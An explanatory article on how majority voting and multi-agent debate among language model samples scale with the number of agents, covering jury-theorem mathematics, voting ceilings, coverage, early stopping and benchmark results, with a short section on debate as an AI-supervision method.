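# Majority voting and debate among language model agents: how each scales with the number of agents

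## What voting and debate among language model agents are, and what it means for them to scale

Majority voting and multi-agent debate both produce a single answer from several runs of a language model. In a majority vote, each run answers the question alone, and a program returns the most frequent answer. In a debate, each run also reads the other runs' answers and answers again, one or more times, before the program counts the answers. Both methods use extra computation on each question to try to improve accuracy, without changing the model. How much this improves accuracy depends on the coordination protocol, the rule that determines what information the runs share and how their answers are combined into one.

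### Why one model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is: if token i has score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

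pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If only two tokens are plausible at some step, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. One different token early in a calculation can change the rest of it, so two runs on the same question may end in different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used 1.0 and limited each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

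An agent here is one such run. Elsewhere in AI research the word usually means a system that plans, keeps a memory and uses tools, but in most work on voting and debate it means something much simpler. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), for example, queries one model repeatedly with independent random seeds and counts each call as an agent. Copies of one model share all their parameters, and in the formal set-up of *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) they differ only through sampling. Five such agents are more like one student taking the same exam five times than five students taking it once. Teams can also mix different models, though this is less common. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. All agents in a debate ran on the same model in 81.5%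 of the designs and on different models in 27.8%, with some designs trying both.

### One question under both protocols

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, tested their procedure on arithmetic expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The correct value is 12 + 315 + 0 − 81 = 246. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that five copies of a small model answer independently:

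- Agents A and B answer 246.
- Agent C answers 486, having added 12 and 15 before multiplying.
- Agent D answers 236, having worked out 15 × 21 as 305.
- Agent E answers 327, having dropped the last term.

The answer 246 gets two votes and every other answer gets one, so the program returns 246. This is strictly a plurality vote, because no answer has more than half the votes, but the literature uses "majority vote" for both. When all the answers come from one model, the method is also called self-consistency.

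The program that counts the votes has to treat "246" and "246.0" as the same answer, and it must not pick up a number from the middle of an agent's working. Choi and colleagues found that the method of extracting answers can by itself reverse a comparison between voting and debate. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. With the extraction rule from Du and colleagues' earlier work, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues instead told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

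A debate begins with the same five independent answers, which make up round 0. A plain vote counts these answers, so it is a debate with zero rounds. In round 1, each agent receives the question again with its own answer and the other four, all with their reasoning, and is told to use them as advice when updating its answer. All five agents revise at the same time, and the program counts the new answers. A longer debate repeats the exchange with the latest answers each time.

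When the agents revise their answers, C, D and E may find their mistakes by comparing their working with A's, and all five then answer 246. D and E may instead adopt C's order of operations, in which case 486 wins by three votes to two. A and B may even switch to 486 too.

Some debate protocols differ from the one in the example. Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of debate and adopted a working one, in which two or more AI agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes one-way feedback and agents reviewing their own work. In 38.4% of the designs they reviewed, a separate agent, called a judge, makes the final decision, but the usual pattern is the one in the example, where every agent reads the full text of every answer and a vote decides the result. Some papers count the independent answers as round one, so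 "three rounds" may mean only two exchanges.

### What can grow: agents, rounds and tokens

A protocol scales if its accuracy keeps rising as it uses more agents, rounds or tokens. N agents produce N answers in a vote and N × (R + 1) answers in a debate of R rounds. In the example, the vote uses five answers and the one-round debate uses ten, so comparing them with five agents each gives the debate twice as many answers.

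The number of tokens grows even faster, because agents in a debate read answers as well as write them. Suppose the question takes 30 tokens and each answer 100. Five votes then use 5 × 130 = 650 tokens. In round 1 of the debate, each agent reads the question and five answers and writes a sixth, which takes 630 tokens. Including the 650 tokens for the initial answers, the whole debate uses 650 + 5 × 630 = 3,800. Ten independent votes, which produce the same number of answers, would use 1,300. Doubling the team to ten agents doubles the tokens used by the vote but raises the debate's total to 12,600, because N agents each reading N answers makes N² readings per round.

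Measurements of token use and running time show the same gap. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each debate had three agents answering three times each, and each vote used nine independent answers. The two protocols generated almost the same amount of text (a ratio of 1.06), but debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens and took 1.6 times as long. A fair test therefore has to state whether it holds the number of agents, the number of answers or the amount of compute equal.

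*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) treats the amount of text each agent must read as a separate scaling quantity. The model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once, sets a hard limit on this amount. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debate transcripts had been overflowing the window without warning. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 percentage points before they fixed the problem, and the two were level afterwards.

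Adding agents also has a different effect from adding rounds of debate. On one benchmark in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), accuracy rose with the number of debating agents up to four and then fell. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more than two.

### What can be measured

Four quantities describe how well a team of agents did. The average accuracy of one agent is the share of individual answers that are correct. The accuracy of the final answer depends only on what the vote returns. Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right. Agreement, in its simplest form, is the share of pairs of agents that give the same answer. Five agents make ten pairs. The table applies all four quantities to the example.

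| Answers | Correct agents | Voted answer | Covered? | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0: 246, 246, 486, 236, 327 | 2 of 5 | 246, correct | yes | 1 of 10 |
| Round 1, slips repaired: 246 five times | 5 of 5 | 246, correct | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Round 1, error spreads to D and E: 246, 246, 486, 486, 486 | 2 of 5 | 486, wrong | yes | 4 of 10 |
| Round 1, error spreads to all: 486 five times | 0 of 5 | 486, wrong | no | 10 of 10 |

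When the agents correct their mistakes, average accuracy rises from 40% to 100%, but the final answer is the same as the vote's. When the error spreads to D and E, average accuracy stays at 40% and agreement rises, but the final answer changes from right to wrong. The agents agree completely in both the best and worst outcomes.

Over several questions, the agents' average accuracy can rise while the accuracy of the vote falls. Suppose D and E adopt the error on one question, as before, and on a second question the number of correct agents rises from three to all five after the debate. Across the two questions, average accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, but the vote goes from two correct answers to one.

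Real models show this pattern too. Choi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice everyday-knowledge questions. A single copy answered 67.7% correctly, and after five copies debated for two rounds, the average agent answered 73.1% correctly. But a vote over the five initial answers scored 78.0%, and a vote after the debate scored 72.7%. Debate raised the average agent's accuracy by about five points and lowered the vote's by about five, so whether it appears to help depends on which of the two a paper reports.

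Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, also measured agreement among agents. When Qwen2.5-7B agents debated hard word problems, their agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is full consensus. Debate raised accuracy by 16.4 points. A reflection control, in which agents revised just as often but saw only their own earlier answers, raised accuracy by 18.2 points.

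Coverage limits selection, which is the choice of one answer to return without knowing which is correct. A vote cannot return an answer that no agent gave, and it can easily pass over a correct answer that only one agent gave. *AgentFugue* (2026) measured coverage and selection separately for teams of one to eight copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on questions that require long web searches. The correct answer was among the agents' results more often than the selection rule picked it.

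### The benchmarks

Experiments on voting and debate mostly use questions whose answers a program can check. MMLU consists of four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten choices. GPQA contains four-choice questions on graduate-level science, 198 of which make up its Diamond subset. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems with numerical answers, and GSM-Hard uses similar problems with larger numbers.

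The answer format affects how votes are distributed. A four-choice question has only three wrong options, so agents that are wrong often agree. Wrong numerical answers are more varied, as 486, 236 and 327 were above, so a correct answer can win with two votes out of five. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured an initial agreement of about 0.97 among copies of Qwen2.5-7B on difficult MMLU questions, against 0.51 on GSM-Hard.

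Most of the direct measurements come from small open models, partly because they cost less to run and partly because the strongest models already answer many of these questions correctly. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models for the second reason, since debate can improve little when a single agent rarely fails. The benchmarks alone cannot establish how far the results apply to stronger models on harder work.

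### Debate before a judge

Debate has an older meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

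Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to assess only this last point, not everything about both places. Their proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

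In this scheme, debate is mainly a training method, and the trained agents can later answer without debating. Its success depends on whether the judge reaches the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When language models were the judges, no protocol with several judges improved group accuracy significantly, even as the number of judges grew.

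Multi-agent debate like that in the arithmetic example happens when the model is in use and involves no training. The agents normally aren't assigned sides or rewarded for winning. Some designs borrow from the older scheme by assigning opposing positions or adding a judge, but most studies of how accuracy changes with the number of debating agents use cooperative debate.

### A short chronology

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, and Du and colleagues introduced the debate procedure described above in 2023. In 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues made the broadest claim of the period in *More Agents Is All You Need*, that performance scales with the number of agents through sampling and voting alone. Interest grew quickly. Motger and colleagues reviewed 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although their search ended in July 2025. More sceptical comparisons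 appeared in 2025. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks, and none consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies. Choi and colleagues traced most of debate's apparent gain to the vote over the initial answers. In 2026, *M3MAD-Bench* found that adding agents generally helped but adding rounds made little difference, while Ferreira and colleagues found that debate at best tied with a vote over the same number of answers.

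## How a vote improves as independent answers are added

A vote over independent answers becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter is more likely to give the correct answer than any other answer. The French mathematician Condorcet published the two-option version, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such results are the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to decide correctly.

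Repeated samples from one language model fit the theorem's assumptions much better than human jurors, who talk to each other and differ in skill. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that samples drawn with the same prompt and settings are independent on any given question, and each has the same probability of being correct.

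### Two options

Suppose that N voters, with N odd, answer a yes-or-no question, and each is correct with probability p. The probability of exactly k correct votes is

C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. The majority is correct when k is more than half of N, so its accuracy is the sum of these terms from k = (N + 1)/2 up to N. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are correct with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore correct with probability 0.648.

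| Accuracy of one voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

The rows for 0.60 and 0.40 are symmetric because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" turns one case into the other. Adding independent votes makes the more likely answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

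Two extra votes can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both new votes go against it. When a team grows from three voters to five, this corrects a wrong result with probability 3p(1 − p)² × p² and overturns a correct one with probability 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p)². The difference is 3p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1), which is about 0.035 at p = 0.6. It is negative when p is below one half, so extra votes then reduce accuracy. Each further pair of votes adds less than the pair before it. Adding a single vote to an odd-sized team doesn't change its accuracy if a coin flip settles ties, so four voters are exactly as accurate as three.

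### More than two options

With more than two options, the correct answer can win a plurality vote even if each voter has less than a 50% chance of choosing it. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any given wrong one, the probability that the correct answer wins approaches 1 as independent voters are added.

Suppose each voter picks the correct answer to a question with probability 0.40 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. With three voters, the correct answer gets at least two votes with probability 0.352. All three voters disagree with probability 0.21, and a random choice among their answers is then correct a third of the time, which adds 0.07. The vote's accuracy is therefore 0.422, only slightly better than one voter's 0.40.

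List and Goodin calculated results for larger cases, counting every tie as a failure. The table lists the correct answer's probability first, and the margin is how far it exceeds the probability of the most likely wrong answer.

| Probabilities of the answers | Margin | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 |
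| 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 |

In the first row, the probability of a correct result reaches 0.965 only with 1,001 voters. Each voter in the third row is less accurate than those in the first, but 51 of them do far better as a group. Their errors are spread over four wrong answers, so no single wrong answer gets many votes.

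### Why scattered errors help

*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Each of 16 calls to a model returns the correct answer with probability 0.3, a wrong answer with probability 0.6, and no usable answer with probability 0.1. If only one wrong answer is possible, the vote is correct 7.4% of the time. If 32 wrong answers are equally likely, the vote is correct 88.7% of the time, although each call is as accurate as before.

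The effect was also tested on a real model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the task of sorting 16 words. Shuffling the input words before each call made the model's mistakes less repetitive. The accuracy of a 16-sample vote rose from 57.4% to 78.5%, while the accuracy of a single call barely changed. Shuffling the input did little on MMLU-Pro. On the largest fresh set of questions, it raised the vote's accuracy by 0.26 points, which is within the margin of error.

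Choi and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B also show the contrast between open and multiple-choice answers. A single copy scored 81.4% on arithmetic expressions and 78.7% on four-choice questions in professional medicine. A majority vote among five copies raised the arithmetic score to 99.0% but the medical score only to 79.4%. The answer format may explain part of this difference, but the model may also have made the same medical errors every time.

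Voting can work less well when correct answers take different forms. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied voting to systems that operate websites, sampling several possible next actions at each step and carrying out the most common one. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, the success rate rose from 38.8% with one sample to 43.2% with ten, then fell by 0.2 points with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, it fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty. Equivalent actions with different wording probably split the vote.

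### How many votes a small margin demands

The number of votes needed depends mainly on the margin. Let d be the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival, and let m be the number of options. According to the bound in *PACE* (2026), a plurality vote over N independent answers is correct with probability at least

1 − (m − 1) × exp(−N × d²/2).

The bound comes from comparing the correct answer with one rival at a time. Each vote changes the correct answer's lead by +1, −1 or 0, and by at least d on average, so the expected lead after N votes is at least N × d. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. By this inequality, the probability that the lead has vanished is at most exp(−N × d²/2). Adding this probability over the m − 1 rivals gives the bound. For two options, it is the same as a bound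 that Choi and colleagues use in their analysis of debate.

The chance of failure thus falls exponentially with N, but the exponent depends on the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes required. For three options and a 95% guarantee, the bound requires about 185 votes at a margin of 0.20, 740 at 0.10, 2,950 at 0.05 and 74,000 at 0.01. These figures are conservative. In List and Goodin's calculation for a margin of 0.05, about 1,000 voters were enough. But the number of votes actually needed also grows quadratically as the margin shrinks, so close questions take a great many votes to settle.

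The probabilities in these formulas apply to a single question. A benchmark mixes questions with large and small margins, and some whose most likely answer is wrong, so using the model's average accuracy in the formulas gives the wrong curve. Accuracy on a whole benchmark tends to rise quickly at first, as a few votes settle the questions with large margins, and then flatten, because accuracy on questions with small margins changes little with each added vote.

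### The first measurements on language models

Wang and colleagues measured such curves in 2022 on UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and GPT-3, which have 20 to 540 billion parameters. They compared a vote over 40 samples with a single answer made by taking the most likely token at every step. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, also with up to 40 samples, but compared the vote with a single sampled answer. Both groups averaged results over ten runs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems.

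| Model | Measured by | One answer | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | Wang and colleagues | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | Wang and colleagues | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | Wang and colleagues | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | Wang and colleagues | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama2-13B | Li and colleagues | 35% | 59% |
| Llama2-70B | Li and colleagues | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Li and colleagues | 73% | 85% |

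Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting helps because correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer more often than mistaken ones do. Gains were smaller on the five-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, where PaLM's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. Voting could not help a model that almost never found the right answer. For example, UL2 scored zero on joining the last letters of four words, both with one answer and with a vote among 40.

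They also measured accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. Accuracy kept rising with more samples, but they advised starting with five or ten, which usually brought most of the gain. Some of the gain from a small vote only recovers accuracy lost to random sampling. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% when it always took the most likely token and 19.7% with one random sample. A vote over five samples scored 24.9%, which is 5.2 points higher than one random sample but only 1.3 points higher than always taking the most likely token.

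Li and colleagues found that voting among many answers from a small model can beat a single answer from a larger one. A vote among 40 answers from Llama2-13B scored 59% on GSM8K, compared with 54% for a single answer from Llama2-70B. Across their three models, voting added 6 to 10 points on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and 5 to 11 on MMLU, but only 1 to 4 on a task of tracking pieces in a chess game. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so for programming tasks they chose the program with the greatest total textual similarity to the others.

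One experiment tested the effect of difficulty by having GPT-3.5-Turbo multiply pairs of random integers, add the products and say which of several ranges contained the total. As the integers grew, the gain from 40 votes rose, peaked when they went up to 100 or 200, and was smaller at 400. This fits the theory that voting helps less on easy questions, where there is little left to gain, and on very hard ones, where the correct answer has little or no lead to amplify.

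Newer models have less room to improve on the same benchmarks. In *EMS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the best single model from a pool that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A vote over ten samples raised the model's average across six benchmarks from 83.9% to 84.9%.

### Finding the answer and electing it

The theorem applies as the number of votes grows without limit, but real systems stop after a fixed number of calls, so a correct answer may appear and still lose. Suppose it gets its first vote when a wrong answer already has five and only three calls remain. It can reach at most four votes, so it cannot win. Li and Li call this the gap between discovery and decision.

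If the correct answer is behind, it can still win as long as the number of remaining calls is at least equal to the leader's advantage, or at least one more than that if the tie-breaking rule favours the leader. Further sampling may produce new answers, but an answer that can no longer win will not become able to win again.

Li and Li tested how often this matters with five open models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 models, and a budget of 16 calls. Depending on the model and task, between 2% and 46% of the runs that found the correct answer ended with a wrong one. The correct answer seldom lost because it appeared too late. It appeared and lost in 553 of 2,000 runs on MMLU-Pro, but only 74 of those losses were already certain when it first appeared. In most of the others, a wrong answer then collected votes faster. On a set of grade-school problems,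 41 of the 219 correct answers that first appeared after the eighth call still won.

Drawing more samples does not necessarily close the gap between coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) and the accuracy of the vote. Li and Li examined a public collection of 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-70B. On MATH, going from 16 to 1,024 samples raised coverage from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%.

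### Stopping once the winner is certain

The system can stop making calls once no other answer could catch the leader, even by winning every remaining vote, because the full vote would return the same answer. In Li and Li's experiments with up to 16 calls, this rule saved 28% of calls on MMLU-Pro and 30% on grade-school problems. It changed no answers, so it did not correct any wrong ones.

The share of calls saved by stopping early depends on the margin d between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, whichever is correct. After n of N calls, the leader is ahead by about d × n votes, and N − n calls remain. Voting can stop once the lead exceeds the number of remaining calls, which happens at about n = N/(1 + d), so for large budgets the share saved approaches d/(1 + d). A margin of 0.9 saves about 47% of calls, and a margin of 0.05 saves about 5%. The saving cannot exceed half,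 because even a unanimous leader needs half the votes to be safe. Stopping early therefore saves the smallest share of calls on close questions, which need the most votes.

Rules that stop when the result is probable, rather than certain, save more computation. In Li and Li's comparison, such rules changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 answers. All early stopping also adds delay, because the system must wait for some answers before deciding whether to request more. Running all 16 calls at once used more computation but finished sooner.

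Liu and colleagues applied early stopping to a team of nine different models. Their method, EMS, first consults the models that have most often agreed with past winning answers, and stops when five agree. It reduced the average number of calls from 9.00 to 6.10 and kept accuracy at 86.4%. Most of the reduction came from the stopping rule, which lowered the average to 6.52 even when the models were consulted in random order. Consulting only five random models used fewer calls but lowered accuracy to 84.4%. EMS could stop sooner on some questions, because it waits for a fifth matching vote even when the leading answer can no longer be overtaken. This happens, for example, when four of the first seven models agree and the other three each give a different answer.

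### Disagreement in a reliable vote

Adding voters may make a panel less convincing to people who see the individual votes, even as it makes the majority more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for independent voters answering two-option questions, counting a panel as visibly split when at least two votes fall on each side. With 20 voters who are each 90% accurate, the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is split about 61% of the time.

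The chance of a correct majority and the chance of a visible split both approach 1 as the panel grows, and which rises faster depends on p, the accuracy of one voter. With N voters, the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like pᴺ, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴺ. The two rates are equal at p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at 6 voters when p = 0.6, 14 when p = 0.7 and 32 when p = 0.75. At 0.8 or above, this never happens.

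A split vote therefore doesn't show that voting has failed, but the leading answer is more likely to be correct when its lead is larger. For 14 voters with p = 0.7, the majority is correct 93.8% of the time overall and 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. In this model, the odds that the leading answer is correct are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its lead, so a two-vote lead gives the same odds with 14 voters as with 1,000.

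That calculation requires knowing that p is above one half, and the votes cannot show whether it is. On a two-option question, a model that is correct 30% of the time produces splits of the same sizes, equally often, as one that is correct 70% of the time.

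## Where voting stops improving

As the number of samples from one model grows, a majority vote on a question becomes almost certain to return the model's modal answer, the one it gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct. The accuracy of the vote on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct.

### The modal ceiling

The most likely answer's expected lead grows with every sample, so a large enough vote almost always returns that answer. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains an early theorem that voting accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling.

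The table shows an invented benchmark of three questions.

| Question | Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities of the wrong answers | Vote over very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | correct |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | correct |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45, 0.25 | wrong |

A single sample is correct 45% of the time on average, and as more samples are added, the vote approaches two correct answers out of three. The vote gets question 2 right even though the model usually gets it wrong, because the wrong answers are split among several alternatives. On question 3, one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, so the vote selects the wrong answer.

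The modal ceiling is the value that accuracy approaches as more votes are added. The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading because a small vote, or even a single sample, can score above it.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Consider a benchmark of two-option questions. The model answers half of them correctly with probability 0.85 and the other half with probability 0.4.

| Questions | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes | Limit |
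|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 0.850 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Harder half | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Whole benchmark | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.622 | 0.537 | 0.5 |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 0.089 on the easier questions and lowers it by 0.048 on the harder ones. Going from three to five raises it by 0.034 on the easier questions and lowers it by 0.035 on the harder ones. Beyond five votes, accuracy on the easier questions has little room to rise, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. By eleven votes, the benchmark score is lower than with one.

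Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, analyzed this kind of benchmark and derived the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easier questions, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a correct answer on the easier and harder questions. When accuracy rises and then falls, it peaks at about

n* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

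For the benchmark above, n* is 3.96, and three or four votes do equally well. Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise. If the two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.1, accuracy is 0.375 with one vote, 0.373 with three and 0.387 with five, and it rises towards 0.5 with more votes.

Chen and colleagues also found non-monotone curves when they tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on real questions. The questions came from MMLU's high-school physics section, GPQA, TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods) and AVeriTeC (a set of claims to check). They put every question in multiple-choice form and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

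On the 500 AVeriTeC claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. Accuracy rose on the claims where the model's most common answer was correct and fell on the rest. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the correct verdict 67% of the time on one claim. On another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always return that wrong verdict.

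Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, saw a similar fall with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Average accuracy dropped once the number of samples passed 15. More samples helped on two problems. On the third, the correct answer was 4, but Gemini more often answered 2, and accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. The size of the drop is uncertain because they ran only five trials per problem. Gemini also chose which solution to submit from those with the winning answer, and human experts graded the full reasoning.

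### Coverage keeps rising

A correct answer that is not the model's most common answer will still appear if the model produces enough samples. If its probability is 0.01, it appears at least once in 100 samples with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and almost certainly in 1,000. More samples therefore raise coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, but they don't improve the vote, which returns a more common answer.

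In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting gap with up to 10,000 samples per problem, using Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. For the 8B model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried majority voting and two selection methods that used a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy among the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

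High coverage could partly reflect lucky guesses, since the benchmark checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's GSM8K solutions that reached the listed answer, and more than 90% used valid reasoning. This check covered only grade-school problems and one model. Guessing may matter more for Pythia-160M, a far smaller model whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

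Bay and Yearick reanalyzed the GSM8K samples and used a public set of samples from Llama-3.2-1B. In each of five sampling sessions, the model answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, 256 times.

| Benchmark | Model | Samples per problem | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of the vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
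| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | about 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B's samples included the correct answer for 88% of problems, but that answer won the vote for only 45%. More than half of the samples were correct on 20% of problems. So in more than half of the problems the vote got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered, as in question 2 of the invented benchmark.

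Coverage rose more slowly than the model's average accuracy would suggest. If Llama-3.2-1B had a 27% chance of solving each problem on each try, 15 samples would cover 99% of them. In practice, 256 samples covered 88%, because the model almost never solved some problems.

Bay and Yearick model this slowdown by assuming that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after n samples then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where a smaller α means more very hard problems. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples. Any problems the model can never solve set a separate limit on coverage.

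### How soon the vote settles

On MATH-500, voting accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples and did not fall afterwards. In these measurements, accuracy declined on individual questions but not on the benchmark as a whole.

Bay and Yearick suggest taking a number of samples of the same order as the effective number of answers, or a few dozen in practice. The effective number of answers is 1/Σpₐ², where pₐ is the probability of answer a. It equals 4 if four answers are equally likely, and about 2.7 if three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its median was about 13 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500.

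This rule is a reasonable guide for that benchmark, but the effective number of answers can't determine how many votes a close question needs. If a question has two answers with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is only 2.0, yet settling the question takes thousands of votes. The rule works when most questions have one answer that is clearly more common than the others.

### The effective number of votes

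Another explanation for the plateau is that samples from one model are correlated, so 100 of them are worth far fewer than 100 independent votes. The formula behind this explanation comes from survey sampling. People in the same household often give similar answers, so interviewing ten members of one household provides less information about a city than interviewing one person in each of ten households.

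To derive the formula, score each sample 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let s be the average accuracy and r the correlation between the scores of any two samples on the same question. Each score has variance s(1 − s), and each pair of scores has covariance r × s(1 − s). The sum of n scores has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

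Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of samples that are correct:

s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With k independent samples, this variance would be s(1 − s)/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This value of k is the effective number of votes. If r = 0.1, ten samples are equivalent to 10/1.9 = 5.3 independent ones, 100 to 100/10.9 = 9.2, and 1,000 to 9.9. As n grows, k approaches 1/r, which is 10 in this example. Bay and Yearick call 1/r the correlation ceiling.

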